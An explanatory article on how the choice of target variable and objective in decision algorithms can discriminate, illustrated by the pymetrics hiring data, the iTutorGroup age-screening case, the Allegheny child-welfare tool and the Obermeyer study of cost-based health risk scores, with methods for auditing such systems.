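# Discrimination built into an algorithm's objective: how to detect it and what the law forbids

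## How a designer's aims enter an algorithm

A decision algorithm is a procedure, now usually a computer program, that takes in information about a person and returns a score or a decision. Banks can use them to grant credit and set interest rates, and public bodies can use them to decide on pensions, housing assistance and unemployment benefits, according to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe. In the United States, over 90% of employers screen or rank job applicants by algorithm, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026).

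Many of these programs rely on machine learning. Developers supply records of past cases, and software searches them for features that go together with some outcome, such as an unpaid loan or an employee who stayed. The result is a model, a formula that estimates how likely the same outcome is for a new person. A person has to choose which recorded quantity represents the outcome, and this quantity is called the target variable. People also decide how heavily to count each kind of mistake, what limits the model must meet and what score is high enough. The target, weights, limits and cut-offs together make up the system's objective.

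An algorithm's objective can cause discrimination even when the records are accurate and the designers mean no harm. Their choice of what to predict can put people at a disadvantage by race, sex, age or another protected characteristic, meaning a ground on which the law forbids discrimination.

### From "good employees" to a rejection

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from the hiring company pymetrics for December 2018 to December 2022, covering about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Six steps led from an employer's wish for good staff to an applicant's rejection, and somebody made a choice at each step.

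1. The purpose. The employer wants good employees for a particular role. It has not yet said what "good" means.
2. The target variable. The employer names at least 50 people who already do the job, and pymetrics treats them as the positive examples. For negative examples it draws random profiles from its own database. "Good" now means "resembles the staff we picked". This is the employer's main influence on the model.
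3. The features. Applicants play 12 or 16 online games, which pymetrics designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust and planning. By choosing the games the company also chose which differences between people its software could pick up.
4. The model and its score. Training produces a formula that gives each applicant a number between 0 and 1. The developer decides what training should reward and penalise, and pymetrics aimed at this stage to remove differences between demographic groups.
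5. The threshold. An applicant who scores below 0.5 gets "do not recommend". Some clients preferred three colour bands or five tiers.
6. The decision. Recruiters choose whom to interview and how far to trust the recommendation. With 2,404 applications for an average position they could not read them all, so a low score usually meant rejection without a human look.

Across all applications, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. That gap passes the usual American rule of thumb that no group's selection rate should fall below four-fifths of the highest. But among positions with enough data to test, 10.62% fell short of the four-fifths line for Black applicants by more than chance would explain. This happened despite the company's efforts, and even though the games contain no overt demographic information. The percentages do not show whether the choice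 of the 50 employees, the games, the cut-off or some mixture of these was responsible.

Another employer might mean something else by "good". Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, imagine one that wants personable sales staff but finds personability hard to measure, so it chooses the applicants with the highest predicted sales instead. Sales figures are then a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for something else. Here they are a proxy target, because they stand in for the employer's purpose. A proxy feature is an input that stands in for a protected characteristic, as a postcode can for race.

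A team may define its goal through a series of proxies. For a study by Passi and Barocas, one of the two researchers spent six months of 2017 with the data science team of an American company, one of whose businesses sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. Managers hoped to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying. The staff agreed that a good lead was a person whom the dealer would finance. Few dealers shared their approval decisions, however, so the team turned to credit scores, which it had for about a tenth of its leads and only as ranges. Business wisdom held that a score above 500 greatly improved the odds of approval, and by the end "quality" meant a score over 500. The models did barely better than chance on people with scores close to 500, and the company halted the project. The definition of quality depended on the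 data the team happened to have, and nobody in this account set out to decide who ought to get a car loan. Passi and Barocas report that teams rarely settle such definitions with ethical questions explicitly in mind.

### When the target alone does the harm

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014, last revised 2016) is the best-known analysis of how a designer's aims can produce discrimination. It argues, among other things, that some definitions of a good employee disadvantage protected groups more than other definitions do. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives punctuality as an example. Suppose a company counts employees as good if they are rarely late, and that poorer people seldom live in the city centre, travel further to work, and so are late more often because of traffic jams and unreliable buses. If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further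 out, a model that predicts punctuality will disadvantage them, even when they outperform their colleagues in other respects.

Every entry in that company's attendance log may be correct. Deleting home addresses from the application forms might not help much either, because the software will use any other information that correlates with lateness.

An aim that most managers would think sensible can have the same effect. In *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) consider an employer that selects for people likely to stay for years and work without interruption. This target counts against women who may become mothers, because they are more likely than their peers to take leave or resign, given how families usually divide childcare. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan accept that the employer is acting in its own interest, but object that these applicants have prepared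 for the job as well as anyone else and deserve the same chance at it.

An employer could fairly reply that lateness and resignations cost money, and Passi and Barocas grant that a quality can be unevenly spread across groups and still be rational and defensible to hire for. But the employer's position is much weaker if a different target would have served the business at least as well with less harm to the group. Passi and Barocas also describe two other ways the choice of target matters. Some targets are recorded less accurately for some groups. Arrests, for example, are a common stand-in for crime, but they reflect where and whom the police arrest. Other targets are harder to predict from the available data for one group than for another, so the first group is subject to more errors.

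Even minimizing average error is an objective that someone chose. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2020, reprinted in Stoyanovich's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness*) gives the example of a college that predicts performance from SAT scores. In the example, members of the majority hire tutors, take the test several times and report their best result, while members of the minority do none of this, so the same score means different things in the two groups. If one formula cannot fit both groups, the formula with the lowest average error will fit the majority, because more of the people in the average belong to it.

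Sometimes the problem is the designer's purpose, even when the target measures it accurately. American universities practise financial-aid leveraging, in which they predict how large a discount would sway each applicant and spend their aid where it brings the best return. In an example that Passi and Barocas quote, a university takes a $20,000 scholarship that would cover one needy student's full tuition and splits it among four wealthier students. Each gets $5,000 off and pays the remaining $15,000 a year, so together they pay $240,000 over four years. A better model would only make this practice more efficient. Where wealth differs by race, the practice also shifts aid between races.

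### Other ways in, and the limits of clean data

Concern about designers' aims predates the current wave of machine learning. Friedman and Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996) examined 17 systems, including Sabre and Apollo, the reservation programs through which American Airlines and United Airlines dominated travel agents' bookings in the 1980s. Both programs had ranking rules that favoured flights on a single carrier, and this preference did not come from training data. Someone who flew American from Phoenix to New York and then on to London would find the British Airways connection listed below American's, though both meant changing planes. Ranking mattered because each screen held two to five flights and agents made 90% of their bookings from the first screen.

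"Bias in Computer Systems" (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996) sorts bias into three kinds by origin. Preexisting bias comes from society or from individuals such as the client or the designer, and may enter whether or not anyone intends it. Technical bias comes from solving design problems, including the attempt to put numbers on human qualities. Emergent bias appears later, when the users or the setting change. A designer's aims can introduce any of the three. Bias in an employer's idea of a good worker is preexisting, while bias from reducing that idea to a count of late arrivals is technical. If a firm in a small town where everyone lives nearby sold its punctuality model to a firm in a sprawling city, the resulting bias would be emergent.

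Barocas and Selbst's scheme is closer to the way developers work because it follows the steps of building a model. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) explains it in plain terms for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The table lists their mechanisms and adds whether accurate, complete records would fix each one.

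| Mechanism | How it works | Would better records cure it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of target | The definition of "good" itself weighs on a group, as punctuality does on people with long commutes. | No |
| Biased labels | Prejudiced people judged the past cases and the software reproduces their judgements. A British medical school's program did this to women and to applicants with an immigrant background in the 1980s. | Yes, if anyone can work out what fair judgements would have been |
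| Unrepresentative sample | A group is scarce in the records. With few older employees among the examples, software can miss what made those few successful. | Yes |
| Coarse features | The records lack the detail that would reveal able people in a group. A university's reputation says little about the skills of someone who could not go there. | Yes, at a cost |
| Proxy features | An input truly predicts the outcome and also tracks a protected characteristic. | No |
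| Masking | Someone deliberately picks an innocent-looking proxy to hide an intention to exclude. | No |

A bad target can be hard to distinguish from biased labels. Employers often cannot observe who would have succeeded in a job, so they use their past hiring decisions as the target instead. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) links this substitution to Amazon's recruiting algorithm, which penalised applications from women's colleges. Such an employer has chosen a poor target and also inherited any prejudice in the old decisions. One way to separate the two problems is to ask whether the disadvantage would remain if every record were correct and every group fully represented. With the punctuality model it would, because the commute would still be just as long.

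Ordinary testing gives little warning of this. Developers usually test a model on the same kind of records they trained it on, so a good result shows that the model predicts its target, even if the target was badly chosen. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) mentions a healthcare algorithm that looked well calibrated across racial groups when evaluators checked it against patients' costs, although cost was a poor measure of how ill they were. Coston argues that a model can also satisfy fairness metrics and still predict the wrong quantity, in which case its developers have to reconsider the problem they set, including whether prediction suits it at all.

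### Two kinds of discrimination and three states of mind

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. An employer who rejects an applicant because she is a woman discriminates directly, and so does one who picks a neutral-looking target because it will screen women out. American lawyers call this disparate treatment.

Indirect discrimination, called disparate impact in the United States, means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The employer need not have intended the effect. A punctuality target could plausibly qualify, and the dispute would then be over how much punctuality matters to the job.

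One of roughly three possibilities is that the designers intend to exclude a group. Barocas and Selbst thought in 2015 that this would be the rarer case with algorithms, because employment discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little by paying for an algorithm to hide it.

Designers may know that an algorithm has a discriminatory effect and accept it. The firm Evolv, which built tools to predict staff turnover, found that the distance between home and workplace was among its best predictors. Evolv dropped the factor because it knew that distance could track race, since American neighbourhoods are segregated. Other companies used distance for the same purpose. A company that knows what Evolv knew and keeps the factor may not want the racial effect, but it has decided to accept it for the sake of better predictions.

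Designers may also create a disparity without noticing. Barocas and Selbst expected this to be far more common than deliberate exclusion, and warned that designers can avoid a disparity only if they try to predict it from the outset. Many organisations lack the data to do so. For example, employers decided whether pymetrics could collect demographic information, and race is missing for about 60% of the applicants in its records.

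The same target can fit more than one of these descriptions. The usual account of the healthcare algorithm is that its developers failed to see that cost was a poor measure of need. Barocas and colleagues point out that the health system may have wanted to cut costs, regardless of who went without care as a result.

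## Establish what the system was built to do

Before testing a system's effects, an investigator has to establish its objective. The organisation's description usually covers only the purpose, such as finding good employees or protecting children. The coded objective is what the software is programmed to achieve. The objective in operation can differ from both, because staff override some results and engineers change the software after launch.

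### iTutorGroup: a rule that only needs reading

Sometimes the relevant part of a system is a single rule. iTutorGroup sold online English lessons to students in China and hired tutors in the United States. In May 2022 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sued, alleging that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged about 55 or older and men aged about 60 or older. The agency counted more than 200 qualified applicants whom the company had rejected in early 2020 because of their age.

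One of them discovered the rule by applying twice. According to the EEOC's complaint, as the trade publication HR Dive reported it, she first gave her real birth date, and the company rejected her immediately. About a day later she applied again, changing only her birth date to a more recent one, and the company offered her an interview.

The law firm Seyfarth pointed out that several news outlets had called this an artificial intelligence case, although the complaint described only a form that asked for birth dates and a program that rejected people above the age limits. The alleged rule had no target variable or training data. It would reject a woman of 57 and let through a man of the same age, so an investigator can see that it treats people differently by age and sex just by reading it, without statistics or a theory about proxies.

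In a settlement set out in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York's *Consent Decree* (2023), iTutorGroup agreed to pay rejected applicants $365,000, half as back pay and half as damages. It may not screen tutors by age or sex, or ask for a birth date before making an offer. Most of its other duties begin only if it resumes hiring American tutors, which it had stopped doing by then. The decree contains no findings of fact, and iTutorGroup denied all the allegations. It also disputed that its tutors were employees, whom the age discrimination law protects, rather than independent contractors.

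The lawsuit settled before it reached the software. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc* shows that the parties planned to address whether tutors were employees before turning to the rejected applicants, and they settled before that second stage. As a result, the public documents describe the rule differently. Seyfarth's account of the complaint has the software rejecting women aged 55 or older, while the decree describes women over 55. The code would have shown whether the software rejected women who were exactly 55.

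### What to obtain

Most systems take more work. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool is a useful example because outsiders have examined it closely. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used it since 2016 to help its child welfare hotline staff decide which reports to investigate. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union, drew on records the county supplied: the weights of several versions of the tool, training data with roughly 800 variables, and three months of live data.

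An investigator should ask for eight things, roughly in this order.

1. The specification and the contract. These show what the buyer asked for, who chose the target and who holds the records. It is worth asking both the developer and the deployer, since neither may have everything. The employers who used pymetrics picked the model employees, for instance, while pymetrics built the model.
2. The target definition. The exact wording matters, including any time limit. In Allegheny the target is whether the county will remove a child from home and place the child in foster care within two years of the report.
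3. The loss or reward function. Training tries to make this formula as small or as large as possible, so it shows which mistakes the designers treated as costly. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed a data science director whose team optimised essay-scoring software for the most prominent measure in the field. The resulting model was accurate on middling essays but almost never gave the top mark, even though some students tried 30 or more times to get it.
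4. The weights. When an objective combines several outcomes, the weights show how much each one counts. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, imagine a police force in which some officers are good at making arrests and others at building rapport with residents. A model that counts only arrests will fill the force with the first kind. Each input also has a weight, which shows, for example, how far a parent's time in jail raises a family's score.
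5. Hard-coded rules. People write these by hand, and they apply whatever the model has learned. In Allegheny one such rule judges a household by its highest-scoring child. The ACLU gives the example of a report about a five-year-old who scores 5 out of 20. If a 15-year-old in the same family scores 18, the whole family counts as high-risk.
6. Thresholds. In Allegheny a score of 18 or more, in a case with a child under 16, means an investigation unless a supervisor overrides it. It helps to ask what a score means, too. A 20 places a child in the top 5% of the developers' test records from 2010 to 2014, yet the county removes fewer than half of the children who receive it. Some thresholds operate earlier, during development. Allegheny's developers described the cut-off they used to select inputs as "rather arbitrary", and it could have decided whether a family's past eligibility for public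 benefits counted at all.
7. Performance measures. These show what the team regarded as success and when it would have given up. One of Guerdan and colleagues' interviewees used a minimum of 0.7 on a common scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.
8. The change log. Without dates and version numbers, nobody can match a complaint to the version that produced the decision. Allegheny changed its rules for turning scores into recommendations several times during the life of the tool's second version. A log also exposes edits that change the objective after launch, such as those US immigration authorities made to their detention tool.

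### Spotting the gaps

Writing the target as an ordinary sentence beside the organisation's own description makes it easier to compare the purpose with the code. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes a model that supports staff in responding to reports of suspected child abuse or neglect. The code predicts which children the county itself will later place in foster care. These may be close, but they are not the same, and the difference is worth testing separately. The scope also differs. The ACLU notes that the tool plays no part in deciding whether to investigate reports of abuse or severe neglect, because state law already requires those investigations.

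Reviewing individual cases can reveal flaws in a definition. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed a data scientist who worked with a vet to find animals that the current definition of a disease had mislabelled. The data scientist then changed the definition and repeated the process 20 to 30 times. An investigator can similarly ask experienced staff which past cases the system should have ranked highest and compare their answers with the system's scores.

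To find where a system's operation differs from its code, an investigator needs both the system's recommendation and the final decision in each case, broken down by group. Allegheny's guidelines strongly encourage staff to investigate the highest-scoring reports, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), but staff can disagree. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes research by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, who found that the tool's recommendations were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them. A test of the software alone would therefore overstate the racial gap in who is investigated, and the final decisions alone would hide some of the software's bias. The two tests should give similar results where recruiters rarely look at low-scoring applicants, as with pymetrics.

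A live system can differ from its documentation even when nobody overrides it. A technical glitch caused the first version of Allegheny's model to miscalculate risk scores, and the weights in use in July 2021 differed slightly from the published ones because the developers had updated the model. An investigator can catch such differences by running a few known cases through the live system and checking the scores against the documentation.

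### Why that target?

The files may record the final target without the reason for choosing it. The best evidence on how such choices are made is Passi and Barocas's fieldwork at a company that sold leads to car dealers. The researcher on site worked as a data scientist in a team of eight to eleven people and so could attend ordinary meetings. The study also drew on more than 50 interviews with data scientists, analysts, managers and executives.

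Before the team settled on credit scores above 500, staff had treated the task as a matching problem, in which the software would send each person to the dealer most likely to finance them. That failed because dealers had little reason to share their decisions. Credit scores were also hard to use. American law barred the company from getting exact scores without each person's consent, and the ranges it got from outside firms overlapped. For example, one firm might use 451–500 and another 476–525. A single cut-off at 500 appealed to the team partly because it avoided most of these problems. The team considered buying better data from the credit bureau Experian but could not tell in advance whether it would help, and decided against it.

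The choice between the two versions was based on cost, accuracy and the available data, though the versions would have treated people quite differently. Matching would have given nearly everyone a chance with some dealer, but it would have repeated any past prejudices of the dealers. The cut-off would not have reproduced those prejudices, but it would have excluded everyone below 500, including the kind of customer some dealers had financed before. Passi and Barocas do not think either version is obviously fairer. Someone who saw only the final code would not learn that the matching version had existed, though a court might want to compare the two.

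Guerdan and colleagues found a similar pattern among their 15 interviewees, data scientists who worked in education and healthcare. They wanted a target that was valid, meaning that it captured the concept they cared about, but also simple, predictable, cheap to maintain and easy to use elsewhere. They were often flexible about validity, while several had a fixed minimum for predictive performance. The researchers suggest this is because performance, unlike validity, can be expressed as a single number. One interviewee wanted to predict complications of diabetes, found heart problems too hard to predict, and switched to kidney function, which was closely tied to the measurements already in the data. That project was only meant to demonstrate a method, and the interviewee would have been stricter in a clinic.

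Fifteen interviews and one company are not much to generalise from, and none of this evidence covers hiring. Still, it suggests asking every team which targets it tried and dropped, and why. Emails and meeting notes will probably be more useful than the code for finding this out.

### Are algorithms easier to question than people?

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove, provided organisations keep the right records. They compare algorithms with human decision-makers, who may lie about their reasons or not know them. They cite eye-tracking research which found that hiring managers spend an average of six seconds on a résumé. Nobody can rerun a manager's decision to see what would have happened if the applicant had been a man.

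Their argument depends on distinguishing the "screener," which scores applicants, from the "trainer," which produces the screener from past data. People choose the outcome to predict, the inputs to make available, and the training data and procedure. The trainer then builds the screener mechanically from those choices. If the screener produces a disparity, the cause must be one of those choices or a difference between the groups that already existed outside the system.

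With the records, an investigator can test each choice. Retraining the model to predict a different outcome shows how much of the gap came from the original choice of outcome. Changing one fact about an applicant shows whether it affected the result. The woman who applied to iTutorGroup did this without any records. An outside team can also train its own model on the same data. If that model performs far better, the company may have built a poor one on purpose.

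Records can even help show motive. Suppose a company chose punctuality as the system's target and insists that it values punctuality above everything else. That would be hard to believe if the company had ignored punctuality in performance reviews and promotions for years.

This argument is persuasive about what a system does and which choice caused a disparity, but weaker on why people made that choice. Stored data and code from the car-lead project would show a dividing line at 500, but not the word-of-mouth wisdom or the overlapping ranges that led people to put it there. Kleinberg and colleagues also make their claim conditional on rules requiring organisations to store and hand over these materials, and there are at least three obstacles in practice.

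The first is trade secrecy. Katyal, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that proprietary algorithms are hard to obtain through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over evidence. She adds that courts too often refuse to let criminal defendants see the source code of software that produced the evidence against them. A judge can order disclosure to the other side only, keeping the material from the public. The judge in the iTutorGroup case signed a confidentiality order at the company's request before the parties settled. But this is little help to people who have not sued. They may have to rely on published material or, in some places, a statutory right to an explanation. Katyal also proposes impact statements by companies and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

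Public agencies often lack the staff to build these systems, so they buy them from firms that guard the details and can charge heavily for updates. An agency that cannot pay for updates may keep using a model trained on conditions that no longer exist. The best time to secure access is before signing the contract, when the agency can still insist on old versions, training data and a right to audit. Even with the county's cooperation, the ACLU had no training data for the first and third versions of the Allegheny tool and did most of its analysis on an update of the second.

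Continual retraining is the hardest problem for the argument, and Kleinberg and colleagues concede that their method presupposes a fixed, stored system. Operators of web search and online advertising systems retrain them so often that they may keep no copy of the version that made a given decision. A law could require them to keep copies. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that after the 2008 financial crisis the United States made firms record every transaction in the $400 trillion swaps market, though they accept that the cost could be large here too. The target and the reward function probably change much less often than the weights, so an investigator may still be able to establish what such a system maximises, even if nobody can reconstruct why it turned down a particular person.

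## Check whether the target measures the stated purpose

To check whether a target serves the system's purpose equally well for every group, an investigator takes people with the same score and compares the groups on an independent measure of that purpose. If a programme is meant to help the sick, patients with the same score should be about equally sick, whatever their race.

Call the score R and the group G. Call the quantity the model predicts Y, and the quantity that matters for the purpose Y*. The target works equally well for groups a and b if, at every score r,

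E[Y* | R = r, G = a] = E[Y* | R = r, G = b]

where E means the average among people who fit the description after the bar. Developers often check the same equation with Y in place of Y*. That tells them only whether the scores are calibrated, meaning that a given score goes with the same average recorded outcome in each group.

Suppose Y* is illness and group b is sicker than group a at the same score. Members of group b then have to be sicker to get the same help. The difference matters most near the threshold, where a few points determine who gets help.

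### A worked example

A care programme admits anyone whose predicted medical spending for the coming year is $3,500 or more. Each chronic condition leads to $1,000 of spending in group A and $700 in group B, and the model predicts everyone's spending perfectly.

| Chronic conditions | Spending in group A | Admitted? | Spending in group B | Admitted? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | $3,000 | No | $2,100 | No |
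| 4 | $4,000 | Yes | $2,800 | No |
| 5 | $5,000 | Yes | $3,500 | Yes |

A patient from group A qualifies with four conditions, while a patient from group B needs five. The fixed-score test detects this difference because, among patients with a predicted cost of $7,000, those in group A have seven conditions and those in group B have ten. Comparing predicted costs with actual spending would not detect it, because both groups spend exactly $7,000.

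More data would not help, because the model's predictions are already free of error. A lower threshold would let in more people from both groups, but group B would still need more conditions to qualify. At $2,800, for instance, someone in group A would need three conditions and someone in group B would need four. If the programme counted conditions instead of dollars, both groups would face the same rule.

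### Cost as a measure of illness

American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their care. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest of these products, and most later work on badly chosen targets starts from its findings.

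The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. A score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the programme. If the score was above the 55th percentile, a primary care doctor received the patient's details and considered whether the programme would help.

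The researchers also had the patients' medical records, which let them measure Y*. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings, which depend less on how doctors record diagnoses, also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol, than White patients with the same score. The gap in HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points, which according to the researchers implies a 30% difference in mortality.

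The software looked fine when judged by cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

A simple comparison of selection rates would also have been misleading. Black patients were considerably sicker overall, with an average of 1.9 active conditions against 1.2 for White patients, and their share of the places did not reflect this. They would still have looked over-represented, because they made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off.

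The explanation was how much insurers and patients spent on care. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients. When the researchers held the specific illnesses constant, the difference was still $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

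The study does not establish why less was spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including poverty, which can make it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work, distrust of the health system, and doctors' prejudices. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Patients with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. Whatever the causes, the gap in spending meant that an accurate prediction of cost would understate Black patients' illness.

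### What a different target would do

The study's best-known finding is that the Black share of automatically selected patients would rise from 17.7% to 46.5% without the bias. The higher figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, data that no software could have had in advance. The 46.5% therefore measures the size of the problem, and a retrained model should not be expected to reach it. The figure is easy to misread as the result of changing the target from cost to illness, which is how *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents it.

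To compare alternatives, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table covers the roughly 3% of patients that each model scored highest. Avoidable costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
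| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Obermeyer and colleagues stress that the three models perform similarly, yet the share of Black patients in the selected group nearly doubles from one model to another. Choosing between the models still involves a trade-off, because the patients selected by the conditions model accounted for about a quarter less spending than those selected by the cost model, but about 40% more of the chronic conditions.

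Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each score band would have made that share 18.3%, a difference the study did not find statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2%.

After their analysis, the researchers contacted the software's manufacturer, which repeated it on national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in those data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. When the study appeared, the change was still being tested and was planned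 for a future version.

### Later work, and whether cost survives

Later researchers have largely accepted this explanation and looked for ways to detect or reduce the problem. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) used synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the real hospital records to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and one with 128, leaving out past spending and demographic details from the second. At every programme size, the smaller model identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also selected more Black patients. An organisation that cannot get a better target may therefore improve its results by removing inputs that mostly help to predict the proxy.

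Finding a bad target may not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method called AEquity and reports that 1,024 patients, half Black and half White, were enough to identify the better target in the cost case.

Cost-based targets still seem to be in use. In their review *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2025) call it "a common strategy" to predict patients' expenses and direct extra care to the most expensive. Bacaj (2026) writes in *Finding the Right Five Percent* that many tools for ranking patients by risk still emphasise how much care people used in the past. She is an executive at a vendor, Conifer Health Solutions, and so has an interest in describing existing tools as crude.

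Some developers still test for racial bias by comparing predicted with actual costs, a check that the software in the Obermeyer study would have passed despite its racial bias. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* (2024) describes a model for Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Its developers tested their cost predictions this way. This evidence does not show how many programmes choose patients by cost.

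### Finding a measure to test against

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the cost-based model would have passed a conventional check of measurement validity. That is plausible if the check pools all patients, because sicker patients' care costs more on average. But the relationship between cost and illness must also be the same in each group, which can only be checked by comparing the groups.

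The comparison depends on how well the chosen measure captures Y*. Medical diagnoses, for example, can miss many cases. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) studied 186,449 participants in UK Biobank, a research project that tested everyone's blood on enrolment, whether or not a doctor had seen a reason to. Of the participants with blood sugar in the diabetes range, 19% had no record of the condition, as did 62% of those with haemoglobin in the anaemia range. Non-white participants and those from the most deprived areas were more likely to have their anaemia on record, and severity did not explain the difference.

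These gaps affected who was selected when Jeong and colleagues trained models to choose which people without a diagnosis should be tested. Models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer people with disease-range results than models trained on blood tests. Among non-white participants with no record of diabetes, the model trained on blood tests selected 74% and found 89% of the undetected cases, while the model trained on diagnoses selected 26% and found 32% of the cases. However, only about 3% of those selected by the model trained on blood tests had blood sugar in the diabetes range.

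Blood tests can also be biased. Jeong and colleagues note that HbA1c may be higher in Black and South Asian people than in others with the same blood sugar. This could exaggerate the diabetes gap in the Obermeyer study, though not the gap in blood pressure. Using several measures with different weaknesses helps guard against such errors. An investigator should also work out which way an error would push the result. If doctors miss more illness in the group that already looks sicker, the true gap is larger than the measured one.

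Sometimes Y* is observed only for people who were selected. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, give bail, credit and medical treatment as examples. A lender learns whether someone repays only after granting the loan, so accuracy figures leave out everyone it turned away. Liu and colleagues work out what an investigator can still conclude without knowing how the selection worked. They get more precise answers by assuming that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, selection is unrelated to the outcome. That assumption may be hard to defend if loan officers or judges noticed things that the records omit. Obermeyer and colleagues had less trouble with selection because the hospital kept health records for patients inside and outside the programme.

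### Re-arrest and past ratings

American courts use risk scores to help decide whom to release before trial. The scores are meant to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime, but the models predict whether police would arrest the defendant again. The fixed-score test would compare re-offending among defendants with the same score, but nobody has a full record of crimes that did not lead to an arrest.

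Narrower evidence suggests that the relationship between arrests and crimes committed differs by group. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research in Seattle which found that concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for White people doing the same. If police are more likely to catch members of one group, members of that group will on average commit fewer crimes than other people with the same re-arrest score.

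Giving the model more information can make this worse. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably offended less, because it takes fewer crimes to build up the same record there. But a model that is given the neighbourhood will correctly predict more arrests for that person, and so will give them the higher score.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues studied 25,918 felony cases from a large American county. They had data on re-arrests but had to simulate re-offending. Leaving out the neighbourhood improved predictions of re-offending if they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to re-offend than others of the same age and record. It made the predictions worse if they assumed that these people were sufficiently more likely to re-offend. Anyone auditing such a tool should therefore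 state their assumption about policing and show how the result changes with it.

An employer has a similar problem if it trains a model on supervisors' past ratings. An investigator could compare men and women with the same predicted rating on something the supervisors did not judge, such as error rates or work graded without names. If the women do better work, the ratings undervalue them.

In the nearest experiment, *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) took 1,112 applications to a master's programme and treated the admissions officers' scores as correct. They then altered the scores to favour men and trained models on the altered scores. They estimated that about 91% of the added gap passed into the predictions. The models were not given gender as an input, but it could be inferred almost perfectly from the text of the applications.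 The experiment shows how readily a model picks up bias in the scores it is trained on, but it does not show how biased real ratings are, because the researchers added the bias themselves.

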